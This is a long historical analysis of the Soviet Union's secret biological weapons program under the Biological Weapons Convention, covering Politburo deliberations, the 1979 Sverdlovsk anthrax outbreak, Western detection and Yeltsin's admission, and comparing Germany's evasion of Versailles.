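The former insiders' silence does not show whether Soviet leaders considered withdrawing. If a few Politburo members had discussed Article XIII, the treaty's withdrawal clause, and dismissed it, a laboratory director in Biopreparat would never have heard. It is just as possible that the idea did not occur to anyone who knew about the program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that they could not definitively resolve "some of the most important questions", including the program's motivation. Russia has not opened the files from 1971, and the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg used begin in 1986.

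## What Soviet leadership papers show about later chances to stop or leave

The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg used come from the files of Vitaly Katayev, a rocket designer who joined the committee's defence industry staff in 1974 and worked on missiles and arms control until the Soviet Union collapsed. He kept notebooks from the meetings he attended and copies of official memos. Katayev died in September 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University acquired his papers the next year. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists twenty boxes.

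The *Washington Post* journalist David Hoffman used the papers for *The Dead Hand*, his book about the end of the arms race, first published in 2009. He puts the collection at more than 10,000 pages (Hoffman, 2011). In May 2010 the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes government records, posted eight of the documents in English with Hoffman's commentary, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

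Katayev's earliest notebooks date from 1966, but they concern missiles. The Central Committee documents on biological weapons run from 1986 to 1992, so they cannot establish why Brezhnev's government chose to cheat in 1971. They do show how later leaders handled the violation they inherited. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted arms control far more than Brezhnev had. Of all Soviet leaders, he was the most likely to end the program or make it legal.

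### Destroying the stocks and keeping the rest

The Politburo was discussing the program by November 1986, according to Leitenberg. Officials called it "Special Problems", even in papers that only the leadership would read. Negotiations on a chemical weapons ban, which was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet military sites, apparently prompted the discussions.

The proposal was to destroy the stockpiles of biological weapons and keep everything else. This would have met the treaty's requirement to destroy existing weapons, though more than ten years late. It would not have complied with the ban on developing and producing new ones. The military would have lost little, because the standby factories could make new stocks.

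The proposal called for destroying the stocks but left the laboratories and factories alone, so it is better described as concealment than as a return to compliance. Destroying the stocks would not by itself show that the government meant to comply, because a government hiding a weapons programme from inspectors would destroy them too. Some of the officials involved may still have seen the proposal as a first step towards compliance.

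Even the limited plan moved slowly. The leadership apparently set a timetable of about eighteen months, and the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat kept asking for more time. Leitenberg finds that destruction did not begin until late 1989.

Nearly three years after the leadership had begun discussing how to get rid of the stocks, the program's managers were still arguing for its value. Katayev's notes from 27 July 1989, which Hoffman reproduces, record Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, telling a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. Kalinin put the cost, on some common measure, at $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological.

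### The Foreign Ministry's attempt at openness

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Officials in Moscow realised he could expose much of the program and began to prepare for questions. Their first argument was about an older secret, the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which the government had always blamed on natural causes such as tainted meat.

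A draft internal note of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep to that story. It also hints that a military compound in the city might have been responsible, so its drafters had reason to doubt the story they were being told to repeat.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed a small change in policy. It sent fifteen people a draft Central Committee resolution. Under the draft, Moscow would tell Western governments that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident and would exchange some information on biological weapons with the United States. The draft did not propose admitting to the program.

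Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later, insisting that there had been no accident at the compound. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans because, as Hoffman summarises the memo, it would contradict all Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, gave way the next day. He called the passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and it was removed from the resolution.

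Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, then complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" such information. Karpov, who had proposed saying slightly more, is the only person these papers show being blamed in January 1990, and nobody is on record blaming the people who had broken the treaty.

Yazov's memo is the most direct evidence in the published papers of how past deception limited later choices. He reportedly objected to even a modest exchange of information because it might lead someone to question the Soviet denial in Geneva fifteen years earlier.

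### What Gorbachev learned on 15 May 1990

On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, based on what Pasechnik had revealed. (Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but the National Security Archive and the Hoover catalogue give 14 May.) Gorbachev asked for an explanation, and the next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry, sent a letter to him and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister.

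In his letter, Zaikov described the program's history and activities. He wrote that by 1985, ten years after the treaty came into force, the military had "12 recipes and means for using them" (a recipe was a prepared form of a biological agent). But Zaikov was protecting the program, and he gave Gorbachev what Hoffman calls "a very selective spin" on it. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world.

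Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew before that day. Hoffman considers his earlier role unclear. Leitenberg says the Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program while he was denying it to foreign leaders. Both can be right, because the denials Leitenberg means began in May 1990. Gorbachev led the Politburo when it took up the "Special Problems" in 1986, so he very probably knew something much earlier, though perhaps not the program's scale.

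The leadership also had talks with the United States at stake that week. On 16 May the party's Politburo approved instructions for meeting James Baker, the American secretary of state, who arrived in Moscow that day. Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze and the head of the KGB were among those who had submitted the instructions on 15 May, the date of Zaikov's letter. The instructions, published as CC CPSU Politburo (1990), come from a Russian state archive, not from Katayev.

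The instructions for Soviet negotiators at a summit in Washington two weeks later run to many pages on German unification, nuclear missiles, troops in Europe and trade. They include a specific offer to begin destroying the Soviet chemical weapons stockpile in 1992 and reduce it to 500 tons by 2002. Biological weapons get a single short paragraph, which tells negotiators to work towards removing "the existing concerns" before the BWC's next review conference, in September 1991, and to propose an agreement on greater transparency. Nothing in it suggests that the concerns might be justified, and it is written on the assumption that the Soviet Union will still be a member in 1991.

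Zaikov addressed the letter to Shevardnadze on 15 May. Two days later, Baker raised the matter privately with Shevardnadze in a car. Baker recalled him answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out."

Gorbachev was evasive too. On 8 June he told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." When Baker pressed him in March 1991, he asked whether it might all be fantasy. The Spectator (1993) reported that he had flatly denied the program at summit meetings. In the exchanges that Hoffman quotes, he is less categorical and seems to be leaving himself room to say that he had been misinformed.

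### Drafting the reply to Baker

Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July 1990, and the two were due to meet in Siberia on 1 August. Officials gathered in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write the answer. A draft survives, *Comrade Shevardnadze’s response to J. Baker’s memo* (1990), as do the talking points Shevardnadze took to the meeting, *Biological weapons*.

The two versions are close, and both open by acknowledging that the Soviet state's prestige is at issue. Both say that no Soviet activity breaches the convention "at present", or "at the present time", and continue, "We have no biological weapons." The careful reference to the present left out past activity. The statement was still false, since by Leitenberg's account the Soviet Union had stockpiles in 1990, and the research had not stopped.

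The final version adds that the political leadership had examined Soviet compliance and taken "special decisions", with instructions to the authorities to ensure that the country rigorously complied. A government that was already complying would hardly have needed such decisions. The addition looks like an attempt to prepare a defence in case the Americans found violations. The leaders could then claim that they had ordered compliance and that anyone still breaking the rules was disobeying them.

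Both versions also mention a planned law that would make breaches of the convention a crime. The law would have been useful in itself, and the convention requires members to take such domestic measures. It would also have shifted the blame for any exposed violation from the state, which had ordered the program, to individuals.

Moscow then offered to let Americans visit any biological site they had named, and to let American scientists work there. The final version added joint research on defence against biological weapons. These offers committed Moscow to making the sites look peaceful, or at least defensive, by the time foreigners arrived. The first visits, in January 1991, left the visitors more suspicious.

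Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and wrote that "lying is always unproductive." The replies continued after he left office. Porfirenko's list includes an April 1991 letter from British prime minister John Major, with an attachment on the Soviet program. It also includes a Soviet response to President George Bush on biological weapons, dated 8 July 1991, six weeks before the failed coup against Gorbachev.

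### Withdrawal is missing from the options

The courses of action that these documents record, together with the two that they do not, were as follows.

| Option | Where it appears | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the stocks and keep the research and production capacity | Politburo discussions from November 1986 | Destruction began in late 1989 |
| Say more about Sverdlovsk and exchange some information | Foreign Ministry draft, January 1990 | The ministry gave it up within a week |
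| Deny the program | Talking points for Baker, August 1990 | Soviet leaders kept to it until 1991 |
| Open suspected sites and present them as peaceful or defensive | The same talking points | Visits began in January 1991 |
| Admit the whole program | No proposal in the published papers | Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 |
| Withdraw from the BWC | No proposal in the published papers | Nobody gave notice |

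Nobody in the published documents proposes or argues against using the withdrawal clause. The participants treat membership as fixed and argue about what to say and what to hide.

This is less surprising for 1986–1991 than it would be for the early 1970s. Gorbachev was trying to reduce the armed forces and win Western trust, so he had little use for a legal right to build biological weapons. Withdrawal would have helped the generals who wanted to keep the program, but they already had it and did not need a legal right to it. The later record is therefore weak evidence of whether easier withdrawal would have prevented the cheating, though it is better evidence of how leaders treat the option to withdraw once cheating has begun.

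### How past cheating made leaving harder

By 1986, withdrawal would have raised the question of what Moscow had been doing during its eleven years as a member. The longer the Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty and publicly denied it, the more violations and lies a truthful answer would have exposed.

A Soviet withdrawal in 1990 would have made the program legal after three months, but the Soviet Union would still have been responsible for the previous fifteen years of violations. Under the general law of treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention of 1969, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Withdrawal would also have made the cover story of permitted defensive work much harder to believe.

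Stopping in public would have done much of the same damage. When Yeltsin banned the work in April 1992, *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived" (listed in CBW Events' bibliography, *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*). Yeltsin could bear this more easily than Gorbachev, who would have had to disown his own statements rather than those of a government that no longer existed.

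The BWC had no inspectors, so before Pasechnik defected in October 1989, Gorbachev could have secretly closed the program without explaining anything to anyone abroad. Closing it would have required money, new jobs for tens of thousands of people and a fight with the military. The accumulated lies made it harder to withdraw or admit the truth, but they made it only a little harder, if at all, to start complying quietly. Quiet compliance became less useful after the defection, because Western governments then knew enough to ask about the program's past.

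A government that has broken a treaty can sometimes return to compliance. The Politburo's instructions of May 1990 confirm that Moscow would dismantle a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States had long called a violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Satellites could photograph the huge radar building, so Moscow had little left to conceal, and demolishing it revealed nothing about other sites. Biopreparat, by contrast, consisted of dozens of institutes and plants whose purpose outsiders could not see, and admitting to one would have invited questions about the rest.

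### Why Gorbachev did not close the program

Gorbachev agreed to cut nuclear missiles, tanks and troops, often against his military's wishes, yet the biological program outlasted his rule. Hoffman told an audience in October 2009 that this "still remains a puzzle" (Wilson Center, *Book Discussion*, 2009). His 2011 slides list nine possible explanations, several of which fit only part of the period.

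Direct evidence that the military deceived Gorbachev comes from his closest aide, who told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the program down and never did. The long delay in destroying the stocks and Zaikov's slanted letter are consistent with this. Leitenberg agrees that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. But deception cannot excuse what Gorbachev did after 15 May 1990, when he knew that a program had existed and that two governments had detailed evidence of it. He could have sent people he trusted to look at the sites, but nothing in these papers suggests that he did.

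Gorbachev's political weakness better explains why he did not close the secret biological weapons program in 1990 and 1991 than why he did not close it earlier. In those two years he faced the break-up of the Warsaw Pact, German reunification, food shortages, independence movements in the Baltic republics and Georgia, and Yeltsin's challenge to his authority. He had also turned to hardliners for support, and they were the people least likely to help him close the program. Leitenberg calls this the weakest period of Gorbachev's rule.

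Gorbachev was much stronger in 1986. Soon after taking power he had turned down what Hoffman calls a "colossal new plan" from the defence industry for a Soviet version of the American missile shield, so he could refuse the generals and weapons designers when he cared enough. Yet the discussions that began that November went no further than destroying the stocks. Hoffman suggests that Gorbachev had higher priorities, chiefly nuclear weapons, and this seems the most natural explanation for these early years. Almost nobody abroad was pressing him about biological weapons in detail, and confronting the military over them would have used up influence he needed elsewhere.

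Fear of admitting a long lie best explains the denials. Hoffman suggests that Gorbachev feared an admission would damage his image around the world and the "new thinking" he stood for. Yazov's memo shows the same worry inside the government, and the state's prestige comes up in the first paragraph of the replies to Baker. The fear was reasonable, because Gorbachev was asking Western governments to trust his signature on several other treaties.

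Still, Gorbachev could have first admitted the program to Bush or Thatcher in confidence and asked for time. Washington and London kept their protests private, and a British minister was still declining to publish the exchanges in January 1993 (Hansard 1993). The secret might have leaked, but the alternative was to deny the program to people who had been debriefing one of its directors.

Hoffman also suggests that the military wanted a strategic reserve. This is plausible and fits the plan to keep the factories. His suggestion that Gorbachev wanted something to counter the American missile shield has no support in the published papers and is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's refusal to build a Soviet shield. Hoffman also notes that Gorbachev heard that the United States still had its own program. If Gorbachev believed it, closing the Soviet program would have looked like disarming alone.

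Deception and weakness thus help explain why the work continued. Fear of exposure explains why Gorbachev lied about it, but not why he didn't close the program in 1986–1989, when he could have done so without telling anyone.

### How much the silence proves

If anyone had formally proposed leaving the BWC between 1986 and 1991, Katayev would probably have known. He belonged to the working group that handled Soviet arms control policy, which brought together five bodies, including the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the Central Committee's own departments. He also attended meetings in Zaikov's office, and he had read Karpov's draft resolution and objected to it. The Foreign Ministry would have had to prepare any notice of withdrawal, and some trace of the plan should have reached him. The absence of any such plan from his papers is therefore fair evidence that withdrawal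 was never a serious official proposal in those years.

The lack of any mention of withdrawal in these papers is weaker evidence that nobody thought of it. Gorbachev, Zaikov and Yazov could have dismissed the idea in a conversation that none of them wrote down. The National Security Archive has also posted only eight documents from a very large collection. No title in Porfirenko's list of chemical and biological files mentions leaving the convention, but the titles can be misleading. For example, the list describes the report to Gorbachev of 15 May 1990 as concerning chemical weapons, although it was about biological weapons.

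The papers prove nothing about 1971. When Brezhnev and his colleagues approved the expansion, they had no treaty breach to explain. By 1986 the Politburo had inherited a violation, a large workforce and a long series of denials, all of which made leaving the treaty less attractive.

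## What outsiders detected and what detection cost Moscow

Cheating made sense for Moscow only if exposure was unlikely, slow to come or not very damaging. According to NTI, American and British intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet biological weapons program before the BWC took effect but could not confirm it. The suspicion was also public. CBW Events lists the headline "Laird Exhorts Russia to Destroy Germ Weapons" from 31 March 1972, ten days before the signing ceremony. Possessing the weapons was still legal when Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, made this appeal, and the United States signed the treaty anyway, so Soviet leaders had some reason to think that suspicion alone would do them little harm.

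### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. The epidemic lasted about six weeks. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified American papers edited by Wampler and Blanton (2001), puts the deaths at 68 or more. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and foreigners could not enter the city to check.

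News of the outbreak took about six months to get out. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident somewhere in Russia. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on similar rumours from a Soviet émigré that month, but both thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons laboratory. When the newspaper printed more details early in 1980, analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs that the defence minister had visited, none of which had been understood at the time.

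By mid-March 1980 Washington was asking Moscow for an explanation. CBW Events' catalogue lists a 13 March headline, "Russians Pressed on Germ War". On 24 March the Soviet news agency Tass responded with an article titled "A Germ of Lying", which repeated the story about the meat and accused the Americans of trying to spur the arms race.

In slides for a 2013 talk at CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, Leitenberg counts six or seven formal US protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the BWC and destroying détente. Membership helped Moscow make this reply, because a government that had left the convention could hardly have posed as its defender.

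### Why some Western scientists believed Moscow

The story about the meat was false but plausible. Anthrax had occurred among livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The American account also didn't fully explain why the deaths continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for anthrax inhaled on a single day, so analysts supposed that some of the later victims had eaten contaminated beef.

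The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. According to Wampler and Blanton, he found no sign of the intestinal cases that this theory required, and he distrusted the reports because most were second-hand. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a leak from a military laboratory might have come from defensive research, which the BWC permits.

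The Reagan administration weakened its case against Moscow by also accusing Soviet allies in Southeast Asia of using a toxin known as "yellow rain". Investigators, Meselson among them, eventually found that charge to be unsubstantiated. Both accusations came from the same intelligence agencies, so the failure of one gave scientists a reason to doubt the other.

Even when the agencies were right about the violation, they could get the details wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for the public, correctly concluded that the Soviet effort was too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. But it reported hundreds of deaths at Sverdlovsk and perhaps a thousand cases or more. Its upper estimate of the anthrax released was more than ten thousand times the highest estimate Meselson's team later made. The agency's director conceded in the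 foreword that peaceful and military disease research were "virtually indistinguishable".

In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak toured the United States with the official account of 96 cases and 64 deaths, with all the deaths attributed to eating bad meat. An accident at a secret weapons site had in fact caused the outbreak, but Meselson, a respected American biologist, called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. The scientists' newsletter that carried his *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged the next American administration to review its claims objectively and both governments to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

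### How investigators located the source

Meselson finally got into the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports the findings. Without the hospital records, the team had to rebuild the list of victims. They started from 68 names that the Russian government had taken from KGB files to compensate the families, and compared them with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They dropped three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, which brought the number of deaths to 66. They also counted 11 survivors.

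The team then mapped where the patients had been in the daytime during the first week of April. It knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked. Sixty of the 66 had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Five army reservists helped to establish the date. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to Compound 19. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and very rarely during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that Monday.

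Meselson and his colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the compound on 2 April. The evidence is strong because the addresses, the reservists' timetable and the weather records came from separate sources and agreed. People who had worked in the Soviet program later said the anthrax escaped because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

However, the study could not show that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know what work had been done at the compound. Their estimate of the amount released was small enough to be consistent with defensive research, though American weapons experts thought it absurdly low.

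Genetic work also left the question open. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. The strain was closely related to two vaccine strains and showed no sign of genetic engineering. Such a strain could have come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant. Because the BWC distinguishes lawful from unlawful work largely by its purpose, Moscow could still claim that the work had a lawful purpose, even against excellent physical evidence of a leak. To prove a violation, Western governments needed someone who could tell them what the work was for.

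### What Pasechnik changed

Friendly visits did not supply that evidence. On 6 and 7 October 1989, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Joshua Lederberg, met Soviet colleagues in Moscow and Leningrad to discuss how to strengthen the BWC. The delegation's confidential report, National Academy of Sciences (1989), describes helpful hosts who proposed that each country set up a committee that could inspect the other's laboratories. A Soviet colonel objected that the limits the Americans had suggested for defensive research were too generous. In Leningrad, the director of a military medical institute told the visitors that it did no classified work. This may have been true of his institute, which the Soviet side had agreed to show them.

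Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in the same city. Later that month (Hoffman's date; others say only late 1989), he walked into the British embassy in Paris while visiting France and asked for asylum. Zilinskas writes that British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours.

In *The Trilateral Agreement*, a chapter of a 2002 yearbook on verification, the British weapons inspector David Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States already had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence suggesting an offensive program. But senior politicians took up the matter only after Pasechnik described the program's nature and scale. Pasechnik's account also showed that both governments had underestimated the violation.

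Satellite images helped Western governments plan visits and check what defectors told them. But the images could not show whether a laboratory or fermentation plant was meant to make vaccines or weapons, whereas Pasechnik knew the purpose of his own institute.

### Quiet protests and staged visits

Western leaders were slow to use what they had learned. According to Hoffman, President Bush did not mention the program when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. The British and American ambassadors delivered their joint protest in May 1990. By Leitenberg's account, their governments told Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. Western leaders and diplomats raised it at least six more times by April 1991.

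NTI notes that Washington publicly charged Moscow with violating the BWC in its 1990 report to Congress on arms control, and again at the treaty's 1991 review conference. But American officials had been making such charges for years, and the new evidence behind the latest ones stayed secret. Most of the public knew nothing of Pasechnik until The Spectator named him in January 1993.

The restraint was deliberate. Leitenberg writes that neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev further.

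Gorbachev responded to the pressure in 1990 by inviting Americans and Britons to visit Biopreparat sites. Kelly writes that long negotiations over access, team sizes and even vaccinations gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors saw four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At one, officials closed part of the main building, citing quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said suspicious equipment was for agricultural projects.

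Moscow had by then asked for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw derelict buildings left from the program Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Ken Alibek, who took part in these exchanges on the Soviet side, defected to the United States in 1992 and then confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the Western visitors.

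### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral process

In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin told Bush privately that the American accusations were true and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He said so publicly in May. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, and Wampler and Blanton quote his account of what followed the outbreak. He said that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the facility. The military moved the laboratories to another region instead. If his account is right, the worst accident in the program's history, which led to some 66 deaths and an American inquiry, changed only where the work took place.

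Yeltsin disclosed the program partly under American pressure. According to Leitenberg, the Americans gave his foreign minister a CIA summary of it at the end of 1991 and then forced the public disclosure. Another defector then reported that Pasechnik's old institute was still doing suspicious work, and on 22 August 1992 the British and American governments protested again.

US, UK and Russian officials met in Moscow in September and issued what became known as the Trilateral Statement. It recorded that Russia had "confirmed the termination of offensive research", which amounted to an admission that such research had taken place. Russia said it had also halved the staff of its military biological programs, cut their research funding by 30% and dissolved the Defence Ministry department responsible for offensive work. It agreed to let the other two governments visit any non-military biological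 site and invited them to join an investigation of Pasechnik's institute.

That investigation took place in November 1992. Kelly recalls that the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators then reported that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time.

According to a British minister's statement to the UK Parliament, American and British officials then visited four Russian sites, in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian officials visited three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994. At three of the Russian sites, the Western teams found traces of the old program dating from after 1975. In Kelly's view, the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account but produced no "smoking gun".

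The visits never reached the military laboratories. Russian negotiators wanted agreement on detailed definitions and rules before allowing access, and they asked to see American military medical laboratories abroad. Leitenberg thinks the Russian military used these demands to end the process. Kelly also blames a lack of will on all sides, because other business with Russia seemed more likely to succeed. The last step in the process was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not answer it.

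### Russia's return to denial

Some Russian officials never accepted Yeltsin's admission. In September 1992 the chairman of the committee Yeltsin had created to oversee biological disarmament said he doubted that the Sverdlovsk infection had come from the military site. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior Defence Ministry official, told a newspaper that the compound had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. He said he had compared three explanations on a computer and that sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute had scored highest.

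Yevstigneyev also argued that foreign experts had found four different strains in the victims, which would rule out a single leak. Sahl and colleagues later found no evidence of mixed strains in the tissue they sequenced, but they had specimens from only two people.

Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, but it has never published a full account of the Soviet program. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that the military part remained unknown to outsiders, and he considered it larger and more important than Biopreparat. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) included Russia, with China, North Korea and Iran, in the biological section of its annual report on other countries' compliance. The Washington Times (2025) summarised the finding as a warning that Russian research raises concerns about adherence to the BWC. A Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman dismissed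 the report's 2021 edition as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

### How long the secret lasted and what exposure cost

The table counts from 26 March 1975, when the BWC took effect and the breach began.

| Event | Date | Time since the BWC took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a germ accident reach the West | October 1979 | 4½ years |
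| Washington asks Moscow to explain | March 1980 | 5 years |
| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 14½ years |
| Britain and the United States protest jointly | May 1990 | 15 years |
| Western teams visit the first sites | January 1991 | Almost 16 years |
| Yeltsin admits the violation to Bush | February 1992 | Almost 17 years |
| Yeltsin admits it publicly | May 1992 | 17 years |

The longest gap, more than nine years, was between the first serious accusation and the first inside testimony. During that time the United States was fairly sure that Moscow was cheating but could not persuade everyone else. The program kept growing until 1987, when Gorbachev, according to Zilinskas, approved a secret decree to scale it back gradually.

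The Soviet Union faced light penalties for the program. Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have imposed sanctions over it, and no member of the BWC complained to the Security Council. Moscow did face public accusations, private protests and some embarrassing visits, and it lost much of the benefit of secrecy.

The Americans were much tougher about the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes their warning that they would conclude no further strategic weapons agreements until Moscow corrected that violation. Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar. The Americans seem to have set no such condition for biological weapons. Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in July 1991, six months after the first visits to Biopreparat.

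One reason for the difference may be that satellites could confirm that a radar had been demolished but not that a biological program had closed. A threat to hold up START until Moscow had verifiably closed the program might have delayed the treaty indefinitely.

Some of the later consequences fell on people who were not responsible for the violation. The American company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russian visitors in 1994. Kelly believes that the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in July 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have added verification to the BWC. In April 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. Rissanen points out that this delayed an American program to reduce the danger from Russia's old weapons.

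### What Soviet leaders could have expected in 1972

In hindsight, the cheating seems to have failed, but slowly and with little penalty for Moscow. Soviet leaders could not have known this when they signed the treaty, although some of the reasons were already apparent. The BWC provided for no inspections, the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and foreigners could not enter cities like Sverdlovsk. American officials had suspected a Soviet program and signed anyway. Moscow could reasonably expect accusations without proof, which is what it faced in the 1980s.

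Soviet leaders could also have foreseen that an insider might talk. At its height, some 65,000 people worked on the program, according to estimates that NTI cites, and every expansion added potential witnesses. The state managed this risk by restricting travel and telling most employees very little.

One senior scientist defected in the first fourteen and a half years of the treaty. If the risk of such a defection had been the same every year, the best single estimate would be about 7% a year, or roughly even odds of exposure within a decade. But one defection is very little evidence, and the true figure could have been well under 1% a year or more than 20%. The risk probably rose in the late 1980s, as Soviet scientists had more contact with the West.

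Nobody in 1972 could have predicted that the West would respond mildly, because its response depended on when the proof arrived. In 1990 Bush and Thatcher wanted Gorbachev to stay in power. In 1976 Congress was already arguing about détente, and similar testimony might have lost Brezhnev the trade and credit he was seeking. Still, Moscow only risked that loss by breaking the treaty secretly, whereas a withdrawal notice would have harmed it immediately.

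The people who made the decision also risked less from detection than the state did. Brezhnev, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were all dead by the end of 1989, and Gorbachev and Yeltsin had to answer for the program.

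## Other states that cheated on, left or never joined arms treaties

Soviet leaders could expect to hide their biological weapons for years, they wanted the United States to stay bound by the BWC, and secrecy was routine in their state. Any of these could explain why they cheated on the treaty instead of leaving it, and a single case cannot show which mattered most. Other governments have wanted weapons restricted by treaty under quite different conditions. One could not legally withdraw, some wanted weapons as large as battleships, which are hard to hide, and some wanted their enemies to know what weapons they had.

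### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany after the First World War, cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and the General Staff. Germany had no right to withdraw from these limits. It had taken no part in the negotiations, and one German government resigned over the terms. The next signed in June 1919 because refusing would probably have led to an invasion.

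*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the German army evaded the limits in the Treaty of Versailles from the start. The army re-created the General Staff under the name of the Troops Office. The arms maker Krupp designed tanks and called them tractors. Other work moved to the Netherlands and Sweden, a move the treaty had not clearly forbidden. The Soviet Union helped by hosting a tank school at Kazan and a secret air base at Lipetsk, where almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained.

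All this happened under far stricter verification than the BWC has ever had. Until early 1927 Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany at any time. But there were too few of them, and a German liaison committee usually learned of their surprise visits in advance.

A withdrawal clause in the Treaty of Versailles would probably have done little to change Germany's cheating in the 1920s, because Allied armies enforced the treaty's limits. In 1920 and again in 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy more German territory, and Germany gave in to most of their demands. The Allies would have met a notice of withdrawal with the same threat. Germany also regarded the treaty as illegitimate, and Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept. Versailles combined the lack of an exit with the use of force, so it is impossible to tell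 from this case how much each contributed to the cheating.

Hitler continued the secret rearmament on a much larger scale for two years after he took power. Then in March 1935 he publicly renounced the military clauses, introduced conscription and announced an army of 500,000 men. His air minister, Hermann Goering, announced an air force. No provision of the treaty allowed this, but the likely response had changed. A month earlier Britain and France had offered Germany a new treaty with equal limits. After the announcement they only protested, and in June Britain agreed to let Germany build a navy 35% the size of the British one.

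Germany hid its rearmament while it was too weak to resist an invasion. After 1935, although the law had not changed, Hitler began to exaggerate Germany's strength so that the Allies would think an invasion too dangerous.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

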